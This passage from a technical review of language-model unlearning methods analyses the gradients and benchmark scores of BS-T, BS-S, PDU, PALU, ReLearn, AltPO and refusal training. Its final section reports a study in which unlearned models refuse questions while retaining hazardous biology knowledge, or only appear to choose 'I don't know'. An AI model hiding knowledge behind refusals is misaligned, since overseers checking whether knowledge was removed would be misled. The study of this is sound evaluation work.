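In the five-token example, with $k = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture is 0.83 "Hsiao", 0.11 "She" and 0.06 "Her", whereas GA would put all the weight on "Hsiao". With $\lambda = 0$, BS-T is the same as GA, or as gradient difference when there is a retain term.

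### A sign error in the proof

Li and colleagues explain BS-T through the residual $\mathcal{G}$, the factor in Ren and Sutherland's decomposition that depends on the loss. They write the residual as $\pi - e_y$ for GA and $\pi - t$ for BS-T. For any token $v$ other than the stored one, their theorem then states

$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{BS-T}}[v] = \mathcal{G}_{\text{GA}}[v] + \lambda\, q[v].$$

Subtracting one residual from the other gives $-\lambda q[v]$, not the plus sign stated. The proof in the paper's appendix also reaches $-\lambda q[v]$, but then switches to a plus sign "after rearrangement", which cannot change the sign.

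The proof starts from the wrong loss. It differentiates $-\sum_j t_j \log \pi_j$, the ordinary training loss, and minimizing that would raise the probability of the mixture. The BS-T loss has the opposite sign. With the correct loss, the residuals are $e_y - \pi$ for GA and $t - \pi$ for BS-T, and the identity holds as printed. A training step moves each logit in the opposite direction to its residual, so the extra $\lambda q[v]$ pushes the likely alternatives down, as intended.

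The corrected residual for the stored token is $(1-\pi[y]) - \lambda(1-q[y])$. BS-T therefore pushes the stored token down less than GA does.

### The alternatives still rise

The theorem compares BS-T with GA. It does not establish whether the alternatives fall, and under GA their logits start out rising. Let $S$ be the total probability of the top $k$ tokens. An alternative among them has $q[v] = \pi[v]/S$, so if training can change each logit separately, one step changes its logit by

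$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,\pi[v]\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{S}\right).$$

Under GA the change is $\eta\,\pi[v]$. The logit of a likely alternative therefore still rises under BS-T, but more slowly, whenever $\lambda$ is smaller than $S$, the total probability of the top $k$ tokens. It falls only if $\lambda$ is larger than $S$. Li and colleagues got their best result on TOFU with $\lambda = 0.2$ and $k = 10$. With those values, the logit would fall only if the ten most likely tokens together held less than 20 per cent of the probability, which would be a very flat distribution.

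In the five-token example, $S$ is 0.90, so the factor in brackets is 0.44. One step with $\eta = 1$ raises the logit of "She" by 0.089 instead of 0.20 and lowers the logit of "Hsiao" by 0.233 instead of 0.40. The last column of the table shows a GA step a little over half as large.

| Token | Before | GA, η = 1 | BS-T, η = 1 | GA, η = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsiao | 0.600 | 0.466 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
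| She | 0.200 | 0.283 | 0.242 | 0.245 |
| Her | 0.100 | 0.128 | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| The | 0.060 | 0.074 | 0.071 | 0.068 |
| Most | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.045 |

"She" has a probability of 0.242 under BS-T and 0.283 under GA, mostly because BS-T lowers the probability of "Hsiao", the stored token, by less. With the smaller GA step, "Hsiao" falls to 0.526, the same as under BS-T, and "She" is at 0.245, which is 0.003 higher.

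The difference grows with more steps. After three full GA steps, "Hsiao" is at 0.134 and "She" is at 0.559. BS-T takes between five and six steps to bring "Hsiao" that low, and by then "She" is at about 0.51. Most of the probability that BS-T keeps from "She" has gone to "The" and "Most", which were outside the top three when training began.

### Why BS-T resembles a weaker GA

The close match in the table is not a coincidence. The push on the logits under BS-T splits exactly into two parts:

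$$\pi - t = (1-\lambda)(\pi - e_y) + \lambda(\pi - q).$$

The term $(1-\lambda)(\pi - e_y)$ is a GA step multiplied by $1-\lambda$. The term $\lambda(\pi - q)$ lowers the logits of the top $k$ tokens by a total of $\lambda(1-S)$ and raises the others by the same total. If $k$ covered the whole vocabulary, $q$ would equal $\pi$, the second term would be zero, and BS-T would be GA with a smaller learning rate.

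At the tuned setting, the second term is always smaller than the first. The top $k$ tokens hold at least as much probability as the stored token, so $1-S$ is never larger than $1-\pi[y]$, and the second term can move at most $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ times as much probability as the first. For $\lambda = 0.2$ that limit is a quarter, and the ratio would usually be far lower. If the stored token has a probability of 0.90 and the top ten tokens hold 0.99, the first term (the scaled GA push) moves 0.08 and the second moves 0.002.

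A flatter mixture would make BS-T more distinctive. Li and colleagues mention that one can apply a temperature to the model's predictions before mixing them in. At a temperature of 2, the mixture in the five-token example would give "She" and "Her" larger shares. On the first step, the logit of "Her" would then fall by 0.003, while that of "She" would still rise by 0.055. They don't list temperature among the BS-T settings they tuned.

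### BS-S: suppressing whole answers

BS-T trains only on the stored wording, so it has no direct effect on what the model writes after a different opening. In the earlier example with "typically" and "mainly", the model kept the fact because it still completed "mainly" with "English". BS-S addresses this by also training on the other sentence.

For each question in the forget set, BS-S samples $N$ answers from the model and adds them to the forget set as $\hat{D}_f$. The loss combines the two sets:

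$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-S}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(D_f) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\hat{D}_f).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ can be any unlearning loss. The main experiments use the BS-T loss, so BS-S also pushes down likely tokens at each position of the sampled answers. A developer can sample once before training (off-policy, in Li and colleagues' terms) or keep resampling from the model as it changes (on-policy).

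The theorem for BS-S covers only the off-policy version. It states that one step changes the log-probability of any answer by a sum with one term for the stored answer and one for each sample. Each term is a BS-T push multiplied by the similarity term $\mathcal{K}$. A paraphrase that shares few parameters with the stored sentence can still lose probability if it shares many with one of the samples.

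Their implementation, though, is on-policy, so the samples depend on the parameters, and the full gradient of the loss gains a term for how a training step changes the chance of drawing each sample. Li and colleagues show that their decomposition cannot express this term, and they leave the theory of on-policy BS-S to future work. The gap may matter less than it appears, because ordinary backpropagation treats sampled text as fixed data and omits the term, and their pseudocode contains no step that would add it.

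### What the samples contribute on average

A bigger question for on-policy BS-S is how far the samples push against likely answers at all. Suppose the loss is GA and the samples come from the current model at temperature 1, with nothing cut off. The average gradient from the samples is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x)\right] = \sum_{\hat{y}} \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

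Each step lowers the probability of the answers the model sampled and raises the probability of the ones it didn't. Likely answers are sampled more often, but they also gain more when they aren't sampled, and these two effects cancel on average. The average update is therefore just GA on the stored answers, scaled by $1-\lambda$.

Sampling at a lower temperature breaks the balance, because likely answers then appear more often than their probabilities imply. This is presumably why Li and colleagues ask for high-confidence samples. If whole answers were options in a single softmax, a paraphrase's logit would fall only when $\lambda$ times its share of the samples exceeded its probability. With $\lambda = 0.6$, their choice for the 8-billion-parameter model, a paraphrase with probability 0.285 would have to make up more than 47 per cent of the samples. That is unlikely early in training, since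 low-temperature samples from a model that has memorised an answer mostly repeat that answer. Once the paraphrase becomes the most likely reply, it will dominate the samples and BS-S will start to lower its logit. This correction depends on on-policy sampling, because answers drawn before training would not reflect the change.

### The measured curves

Li and colleagues found that, in a real model, BS-T and BS-S steadily lowered the log-probabilities of both the stored answers and the most likely band of other answers throughout training. Under GA and NPO, the log-probabilities of that band had risen early in training.

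The five-token calculation predicts a slower rise under BS-T, not a fall, so it must be missing something. One omission is shared parameters, through which a push on the stored sentence also lowers its paraphrases. In the earlier softmax over three answers, a paraphrase fell from the first step only if more than 91 per cent of the push carried over. But shared parameters affect GA too, and under GA the band rose. The split into two terms also applies to the gradient of the whole network, so with plain gradient steps sharing alone can't explain the difference, and the small second term would have to turn GA's rise into a fall under BS-T.

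The optimizer may strengthen that term's effect. AdamW rescales each parameter's gradient, so a parameter that receives only the small push can still move at the full rate. The GA run also may not have had a retain term. If the BS-T run did, that could explain part of the difference between them. Rerunning GA and BS-T with the same retain term and the same total push on the stored tokens would test this.

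The fall is less surprising and less informative for BS-S, because the tracked band consists of likely answers that the original model generated, and BS-S trains against likely answers that the model generates. The curve mostly shows that training lowered the probabilities its loss penalizes. The probability that left the band had to go to answers outside it, and some of those may also state the fact.

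### Scores on TOFU

The main comparison covers three Llama models and three forget-set sizes. The score is the harmonic mean of the four-part memorization score and a utility score that includes fluency. All the unlearning methods have a retain term. "Best earlier method" gives the highest score among gradient difference, NPO, RMU, SimNPO and weighted gradient ascent (WGA).

| Forget set and model | NPO | Best earlier method | BS-T | BS-S | Retrained |
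|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 1B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 10%, 3B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 10%, 8B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 5%, 1B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 5%, 3B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 5%, 8B | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 1%, 1B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 1%, 3B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 1%, 8B | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

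BS-S has the highest score of any unlearning method in every row. It scores 0.01 to 0.03 higher than NPO with the 10 per cent forget set and 0.04 to 0.05 higher with the 1 per cent set. BS-T scores about the same as the best earlier method, higher in four rows and lower in two.

At 10 per cent, the size used for the squeezing experiments, the gains come mainly from utility. On the 1B model, BS-S scored 0.59 for forgetting and 0.63 for utility, while NPO scored 0.58 for both. BS-T forgot slightly less than NPO on the 1B and 3B models (0.56 against 0.58) but made up for it in utility. So these scores are not evidence that the new methods remove paraphrases that NPO leaves behind. The forgetting score would barely reflect such a difference anyway, since it relies on the stored wording and a single paraphrase.

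At 1 per cent, BS-S forgets more than NPO. Its forgetting score on the 8B model was 0.37, above NPO's 0.31 but well below the retrained model's 0.53.

Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little here, because the table gives no spread across runs and Li and colleagues chose each method's settings by the same combined score that they report. They also tried 25 combinations of settings each for BS-T and BS-S, but only 12 for NPO and 7 for gradient difference, and luck can raise the best score more when more combinations are tried.

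SimNPO's low ranking is another reason for caution. It scored 0.47 on the 1B model and 0.29 on the 8B model with the 10 per cent forget set, but Dorna and colleagues ranked it first in their comparison on TOFU. They warned that rankings vary greatly with experimental design, especially tuning. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the privacy score, which Dorna and colleagues included but Li and colleagues did not.

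### A second set of experiments

A later study, *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a larger lead for BS-T. It compared BS-T with six other methods on the 10 per cent task, giving each method seven tuning runs. Two of the study's five authors also worked on BS-T, so it is not fully independent. Its statistical score combines forgetting and retention. Its judge score is an LLM's rating of replies to forgotten questions for fluency, relevance, hallucination and correctness. The table shows five of the methods. LUNAR steers the model's internal vectors for forgotten questions towards the vectors it produces when it can't answer.

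| Method | 1B: statistical | 1B: judge | 8B: statistical | 8B: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 6.12 | 0.23 | 6.23 | 0.39 |
| NPO | 5.72 | 4.45 | 6.62 | 1.01 |
| SimNPO | 6.89 | 4.98 | 7.12 | 3.51 |
| LUNAR | 7.29 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.12 |
| BS-T | 7.81 | 7.69 | 8.06 | 7.31 |

BS-T also had the best statistical score on the 3B model and on all three Qwen models tested, though LUNAR had a better judge score on the Qwen models.

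The gap between BS-T and gradient difference is hard to explain if BS-T is just a scaled-down GA. Li and colleagues also found a large gap on the 8B model, 0.63 against 0.50. At $\lambda = 0.2$, weakening the ascent term has about the same effect as raising the retain weight by a quarter, but they had already tried retain weights from 0.5 to 10 for gradient difference. Either the small second term matters more over a whole run than its size in one step suggests, or the runs differed in some other way.

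A method's lead also depends partly on how well each method has been tuned. Yang and colleagues found that averaging the weights of the original model and two unlearned ones often gave a better result than further tuning runs. On the 1B model, this raised NPO's statistical score from 5.72 to 7.08 and BS-T's from 7.81 to 8.15, narrowing the gap from 2.1 to 1.1 without changing either loss. On the 8B model, the gap stayed at about 1.4.

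### Hazardous knowledge, news and Harry Potter

For WMDP, Li and colleagues unlearned hazardous knowledge from Zephyr 7B.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| NPO | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| RMU | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| BS-T | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| BS-S | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

Every method brings accuracy close to chance (0.25), so the methods again differ mostly in how much general ability they lose. BS-S loses far less than NPO but slightly more than RMU.

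The results on MUSE's news articles are closer. BS-S scored 0.27 for reciting the forgotten text and 0.33 for answering questions about it, and NPO scored 0.29 and 0.33. The retrained model scored 0.20 and 0.32. On retained articles BS-S answered slightly better than NPO (0.48 against 0.47), but both were well below the retrained model's 0.56.

On the Harry Potter books, BS-T and BS-S reduced both forgetting scores to zero. Li and colleagues count this as thorough removal, but the retrained model's scores are a better reference than zero.

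| Model | Recites the books | Answers questions on the books | Answers questions on retained text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| SimNPO | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| WGA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| BS-T | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| BS-S | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

A model that never trained on the books scores 0.30 on questions about them. SimNPO is closer to that reference model than either new method is on all three measures, even though Li and colleagues describe its forgetting as far from complete. BS-T and BS-S overshoot the reference and lose almost half of the retained knowledge. They do better than WGA, which overshoots as far and loses more of it. The comparison on the books does not include NPO.

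Yang and colleagues also brought both BS-T and WGA to zero memorization on the books, but BS-T scored only 4 points higher than WGA on retained text (46.5 against 42.1), compared with 13 points higher in the table. The two studies may have used different models for the books.

### Settings, ablations and cost

The mixing weights need the most tuning. On the 8B model with the 10 per cent forget set, BS-T's combined score peaked at 0.63 with $\lambda = 0.2$ and dropped considerably on either side. Li and colleagues attribute the drop at low values to weak suppression of the alternatives and the drop at high values to damage to the model's other abilities. Changing $k$ from 5 to 50 had little effect. This would follow from the split into two terms if ten tokens already hold nearly all the probability, because adding more tokens would then barely change $q$.

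For BS-S, increasing the number of samples per question from one to three improved the score noticeably, and further samples added little. The best score they report is 0.65, equal to the retrained model's, with ten samples and $\lambda = 0.6$. Yet in the same passage they write that they limited the search to five samples because more would not fit on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. They used four samples in practice.

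The table compares several losses, each used alone and inside BS-S, for the 8B model and the 10 per cent forget set. The difference between the two results shows how much the sampled answers add.

| Loss | Combined score alone | Combined score inside BS-S |
|---|---|---|
| GA with a retain term | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| WGA | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| BS-T | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The sampled answers raise the score by at most 0.02. Li and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but NPO's score does not improve at two decimal places. A small gain fits the calculation in which samples from the model cancel out on average. We would also expect a small gain if the samples did remove paraphrases but the score didn't reflect this, so the ablation can't distinguish these explanations. Counting how many sampled replies still state the fact, with and without the extra training answers, would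 distinguish them.

BS-T adds little compute because it changes only the loss. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on the 1B model, seven tuning runs took 1.28 GPU-hours for BS-T, 1.27 for gradient difference and 2.44 for NPO. BS-S is slower because it generates text during training, and its memory use grows in proportion to the number of samples.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the mixing weights usually need tuning for each dataset and model, and that BS-S still lacks a formal treatment comparable to the one for BS-T. The tuning is awkward for a method meant to prevent hidden leaks, because a developer would tune $\lambda$ against the available scores and couldn't use a score that misses paraphrases to find the value that removes them.

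### What the models answer instead

The printed replies, which come from Llama 3.2 1B, are the most direct evidence that the new methods can change an answer's content as well as its wording. The reply mentioned earlier came from BS-T and described Hsiao Yun-Hwa's works as "predominantly penned in the Taiwanese dialect" rather than in English. For the book by Xin Lee Williams, BS-T invented the title "The City That Lights Out" and BS-S invented "The Streetpiece That Split".

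BS-S's reply about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language also doesn't name English, but it degenerates into "translation agony-the-force-is-with-hers-win linguistic language". Li and colleagues acknowledge some noise in this output. Their LLM judge still rated replies from both methods as more natural than those of the baselines, but that comparison used the 8B model, which may write more fluently after unlearning. The similarity ratings in the same comparison have the scale ambiguity described earlier.

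BS-S could cause this kind of damage because it suppresses whatever the model is most likely to write, without checking whether the answer states the fact. If the model has already moved to a fluent wrong answer, or to "I don't know", BS-S trains against that reply too. Repeated often enough, this would leave the model with replies that were originally unlikely, many of which are not good sentences. Keeping only the samples that state the fact would avoid the problem, but it would require a judge call for each sample.

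BS-T's reply is fluent, but it replaces the forgotten facts with a false claim. Hsiao Yun-Hwa is fictional, so nobody is harmed, but a real person who asked a developer to delete a diagnosis might find that the model now attributes a different illness to them. A model retrained without the diagnosis could make the same kind of mistake, so this isn't a failure of unlearning by the usual standard. The false claim appears because BS-T and BS-S add to the list of answers to suppress but, like GA and NPO, don't give the model a preferred answer to the forgotten question.

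## Can the probability be sent somewhere harmless?

BS-T and BS-S target more answers for suppression than GA and NPO, but none of the four controls where the freed probability goes. Other methods do, either by spreading it over many tokens or by training the model to give a vague reply, an invented fact or a refusal.

### What a retrained model answers

TOFU's retrained model mostly makes up its answers to questions about the forgotten authors. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o judged 74 per cent of these answers to be hallucinations. For example, in the stored answer, Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed, but in the retrained model's answer her parents are a makeup artist and a research scientist.

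The retrained model is also confident in its replies. In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) found that the original Llama 2 7B model gave its own replies to forgotten questions a probability of 0.99, and the retrained model still gave its own replies 0.89.

Retraining doesn't make the true answer's probability negligible either. For Llama 3.2 1B, *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports that the informative tokens in the stored answers had an average probability of about 0.95 in the original model and 0.40 in the retrained one. The retrained figure is presumably this high because the question supplies some of the words and the first half of a name predicts the rest. NPO left the average between 0.53 and 0.57.

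Yuan and colleagues think this behaviour is a poor target. Someone who asked for their data to be removed may get a nearly correct answer and wonder whether unlearning worked, and other people may believe the invented details. TOFU probably exaggerates this behaviour, because its retrained model has just been trained on 3,600 question-answer pairs, nearly all of which give a definite answer. A chat model whose training data didn't include a private person's name might more often reply that it has no information about them.

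### Flattening the whole vocabulary

Yuan and colleagues proposed maximising the entropy of each next-token prediction instead of imitating the retrained model. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into primal-dual unlearning (PDU) in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*.

The simplest flattening loss is the cross-entropy between the model's prediction and a uniform distribution over the $V$ tokens of the vocabulary. One training step changes each logit by

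$$\Delta z_j = -\eta\left(p_j - \frac{1}{V}\right),$$

so every token with more than the average probability goes down. With Llama 2's 32,000 tokens the average is about 0.00003. In the five-token example, "She" would therefore fall along with "Hsiao", whereas GA would raise it.

This gradient becomes tiny as the distribution approaches uniformity, so PDU uses the gap between the highest logit and the average logit instead:

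$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PDU}} = \left(\max_k z_k - \frac{1}{V}\sum_k z_k\right)^2,$$

averaged over the positions of the stored answer. A step lowers the top token's logit and raises all the others by the same small amount. If "She" overtakes "Hsiao", the loss starts pushing "She" down. No runner-up can keep a lead at these positions.

Entesari and colleagues also prove that a small gap limits the top token's probability. If the gap is at most $\delta$, then

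$$p_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1+(V-1)\,e^{-V\delta/(V-1)}}.$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a gap of 5.8 guarantees that no token has a probability above about 1 per cent, while a gap of 10 allows a probability of up to 41 per cent. The guarantee holds only in the contexts of the stored wording, so it does not cover what the model writes after "mainly".

PDU protects other knowledge by limiting the retain loss to slightly above its original value. The weight on the retain term grows while the loss is over the limit and shrinks while it is under. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU's 10 per cent forget set. An LLM judge scored forgetting and fluency from 0 to 10.

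| Model | Utility | Forgetting | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Retrained | 0.65 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| NPO | 0.65 | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| PDU | 0.73 | 10.0 | 7.7 |

PDU keeps the model's utility and forgets more than retraining does, but its fluency is the lowest of the four. On the four models Entesari and colleagues tested, fluency was 7.3 to 8.0 with PDU and 9.7 to 9.8 after retraining. In their conclusion, they explain the drop by saying that strong flattening itself hurts the text. This is more convincing than their other explanation, that the drop is a by-product of successful forgetting, because the retrained models never learned the facts and are still fluent.

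Scholten and colleagues had tried the opposite, adding a term to NPO that makes the model more deterministic. Reisizadeh and colleagues object that unlearning should keep the output diverse and only prevent the model from sampling sensitive tokens. A more deterministic model is safe if its most likely reply is a refusal, but if that reply is "She mainly writes in English", the model reveals the fact more reliably than before.

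### PALU: flattening a few words

Zhai and colleagues, whose proportional-sharing formula understates how much the runner-up gains, flatten much less of the distribution. Their method, PALU, uses a language model to mark the sensitive spans in each stored answer, such as a name or an occupation. It trains against only the first three tokens of each span. At those positions it takes the $K$ tokens that the original model found most likely and pulls their logits towards a common value $c$:

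$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\in\text{top }K}(z_i - c)^2.$$

They settled on $K = 5{,}000$ and set $c$ to the current average of all logits. A KL term keeps predictions on the ordinary words of the answer close to the original model's. The remaining sensitive tokens get no training signal of their own.

The table shows results for TOFU's 5 per cent forget set.

| Method | Llama 2 7B: forget quality | Utility | Fluency | Llama 3.1 8B: forget quality | Utility | Fluency |
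|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.000 | 0.627 | 0.889 | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.628 | 0.592 | 0.812 | 0.628 | 0.601 | 0.853 |
| PDU | 0.002 | 0.511 | 0.483 | 0.523 | 0.571 | 0.811 |
| PALU | 0.713 | 0.624 | 0.812 | 0.924 | 0.616 | 0.866 |

PALU's lead over NPO in forget quality is smaller than it looks. Forget quality is a p-value that depends on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and with 200 questions that gap changes in steps of 0.005. A p-value of 0.628 corresponds to a gap of 0.075, and 0.713 to a gap of 0.070, so PALU is one step ahead on Llama 2. It is four steps ahead on Llama 3.1. The difference in utility is probably more meaningful.

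#### What the constant does

Zhai and colleagues argue that equalising the top tokens stops the model from switching confidently to a synonym. Suppose five tokens could follow "her father was a": "doctor" with probability 0.60, "physician" with 0.20, "medic" with 0.10, "teacher" with 0.06 and "chef" with 0.04. If $K = 3$ and $c$ is the average logit of the top three tokens, flattening gives each of those three a probability of 0.29. The model no longer favours one of the three words, but their combined probability falls only from 0.90 to 0.87, so it is almost as likely to state the fact as before.

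The protection must therefore come from a low $c$, which reduces the total probability of the top tokens. If $c$ is the average of all the logits and training reaches its minimum, the top $K$ tokens together hold at most $K/V$ of the probability. In the example this limit is 3/5, and the top tokens hold 0.595. For $K = 5{,}000$, the limit is 16 per cent with Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4 per cent with Llama 3.1's larger vocabulary.

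At that minimum, though, the most likely token would come from outside the original top 5,000. Something like this may have happened in two replies that Zhai and colleagues print. Asked about the occupations of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's parents, the model answered that his father was "a everybody's friend". In the other reply, an author is "everybody's favorite science fiction writer, Bart Popov".

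*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* instead proposes a method that lowers the stored token's probability only until the token no longer dominates its nearest competitors, and tries to leave the rest of the distribution alone. This limits the chance of an exact repetition, but if the competitors are synonyms, it leaves them in place.

One ablation gives only weak support for Zhai and colleagues' argument. With $K = 1$, utility collapsed to about 0.0001, which they attribute to probability moving to synonyms. But utility measures retained and general knowledge, so a forgotten fact that came back as a synonym would not lower it. The collapse is evidence that this setting damaged the model.

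#### Where PALU applies the push

Keeping the probabilities of ordinary words unchanged may matter more for paraphrases than the flattening does. In the earlier example with "typically" and "mainly", suppressing both "typically" and "English" in the stored answer left the fact with a probability of 0.68. If training instead cuts "English" after "typically" to 0.05 and leaves the openings unchanged, the stored answer falls to 0.03 and the paraphrase stays at its original 0.285, so the fact's total probability is 0.315. Any method that suppressed only the fact-bearing words would have the same benefit.

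The other replies that Zhai and colleagues print fit this account. They often repeat the stored sentence but change the fact. Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti won the Prix Goncourt in the training data, but after unlearning the model's reply gives his award as a "Kuwait National Award for Literature". PALU aims for maximum uncertainty, but the model is uncertain for only a few tokens, and the user sees an invented fact with no sign of doubt.

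On MUSE's news articles, PALU left more knowledge behind. The score for answering questions about the forgotten articles fell from 0.64 to 0.44, while the retrained model scored 0.33.

### Overwriting with vague answers

ReLearn, the method behind the token measurements described earlier, uses no suppression term. Xu and colleagues have another language model, DeepSeek-V3, write four variants of each forgotten question: a rewording, one with added context, one with typing errors and one with a different logical form. DeepSeek-V3 then writes a deliberately vague answer to each variant. The answer must be relevant and contain neither the original secret nor a new one, and a second check sends risky answers back for rewriting. The model being unlearned then trains in the ordinary way on these pairs, sentence-completion exercises made from the new answers, general questions and the retain set,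 to which a KL term also applies.

Softmax helps here because ordinary training on a new answer most reduces the logits of its likeliest competitors, which are the stored answer and its common paraphrases. Each step raises the new token's logit by $\eta(1-p)$ and lowers every other logit by $\eta p_j$, which is the gradient-ascent rule with the signs reversed. In the example with "typically" and "mainly", if a vague opening reaches a probability of 0.95 and the old openings share the rest in their old proportions, the fact has a total probability of only 0.04.

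The model could still have the old knowledge even if it now opens its answers differently. If a user supplies "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in", the model may complete the sentence as before, because that context never appears in the new training text.

The results below are for Llama 2 7B Chat. GPT-4o rated relevance from 1 to 5. "Retained" is the share of retained questions whose replies keep enough of the key details and do not contradict the stored answer.

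| Method | KnowUnDo: forgotten | Retained | Relevance | TOFU: forgotten | Retained | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 98% | 4.74 | 3% | 94% | 4.32 |
| NPO, ordinary retain training | 99% | 45% | 1.09 | 100% | 54% | 1.04 |
| NPO, KL term | 82% | 35% | 3.49 | 68% | 35% | 3.15 |
| ReLearn | 88% | 74% | 4.10 | 81% | 98% | 3.55 |

ReLearn forgets less than the version of NPO that collapsed, but it keeps far more of the other knowledge and still answers the question. Its 98 per cent on TOFU overstates its performance, because the test uses the same retained questions as training, whereas KnowUnDo uses new ones. A jailbreak prompt made GA and NPO reveal more, but ReLearn's forgetting rate rose by about 7 per cent. The comparison doesn't include a retrained model, so it is unclear whether 81 per cent forgetting is too little or about right.

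The ReLearn model's replies are fluent but oddly evasive. When asked how fans could reach Priya Gupta, it replied that people seeking "a particular individual" may explore established communication channels. A model that had never been trained on her data would more likely invent an address, so an outsider could infer from the evasiveness that someone had asked for her data to be removed.

### Replacing the fact with other facts

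Mekala and colleagues chose invented answers on purpose. Their method, alternate preference optimization (AltPO), asks the model itself to rewrite each stored answer with different but plausible facts. For Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents it produced a florist and a chef, and a dentist and a financial advisor. AltPO then uses the DPO loss with the invented answer $y_a$ as the preferred one and the stored answer $y_f$ as the rejected one:

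$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_a\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_a\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_f\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_f\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The loss averages over five invented answers per question, and a retain term protects the other authors.

Many of the invented answers begin like the stored one. Over a shared beginning, the upward push on the invented answer and the downward push on the stored one cancel exactly, because the context and the tokens are the same. Training therefore does not push the model toward a different opening, and the probability moves from the stored answer to the invented one at the first token where they differ.

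The results below compare AltPO with the other methods on TOFU's 10 per cent task with Llama 2 7B, averaged over three runs. "Sensible replies" is the share of replies to forgotten questions that GPT-4o mini judged coherent and consistent with the question. DPO with refusals uses the same loss as AltPO, but with "I don't know" answers as the preferred ones.

| Method | Forget quality | Utility | Sensible replies |
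|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 | 100% |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 20% |
| DPO with refusals | 0.37 | 0.59 | 65% |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 86% |

NPO almost matches AltPO in forget quality, but four in five of NPO's replies make no sense. This comparison is the best evidence that it matters where the probability goes, because forget quality, the usual score, barely reflects the difference in replies. A classifier that detects gibberish could not distinguish AltPO's replies from the retrained model's on Llama 2, but it could on Llama 3.2 3B.

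When Mekala and colleagues used only the positive half of the loss, training on the invented answers without pushing the stored answer down, the replies were mostly sensible but forget quality was poor, at about $10^{-12}$ or lower. This seems to conflict with the results for ReLearn, which also has only a positive half, but the two were tested differently. Forget quality compares the probabilities of true and false answers in a fixed wording, while Xu and colleagues scored the replies. Training towards "florist" takes probability from both "civil engineer" and the false occupations in the test, so the model may still rank the true occupation above the false ones. A model could therefore pass ReLearn's test and fail TOFU's, with the old fact still its second most probable answer.

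The number of invented answers also matters. With one per question, forget quality was 0.06, and the model's confidence in its replies was 0.87, close to the retrained model's 0.89. With five, forget quality rose to 0.74 and confidence fell to 0.78. Using five therefore brings the model closer to the retrained model on forget quality, but using one brings it closer on confidence. Mekala and colleagues prefer low confidence, because a separate filter could catch the uncertain replies.

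Asking a model to rewrite a secret can also leak the secret into the training data. Mekala and colleagues therefore used a base model that had never seen TOFU to write the invented answers, and the results were about the same.

### Teaching the model to refuse

The most natural place to send the probability is "I don't know", which uses the same arithmetic as ReLearn. If the model becomes very likely to open its reply with a refusal, every wording of the fact becomes less likely at once.

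Training a model to refuse can hide a fact without weakening it. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods on WMDP's hazardous biology questions. One of them, IDK+AP, trains the model to refuse forgotten questions while a second term preserves its answers to others. The resulting model often refused open-ended questions but kept much of its accuracy on the multiple-choice versions.

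Other models only seemed to answer that they didn't know. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as an extra option to each multiple-choice question, and some GA-based models picked it often. They then replaced the option with an unrelated sentence about the weather in California. When they shuffled the positions of the options, the high rates fell towards chance, so the models had been choosing the option for its position rather than its meaning.

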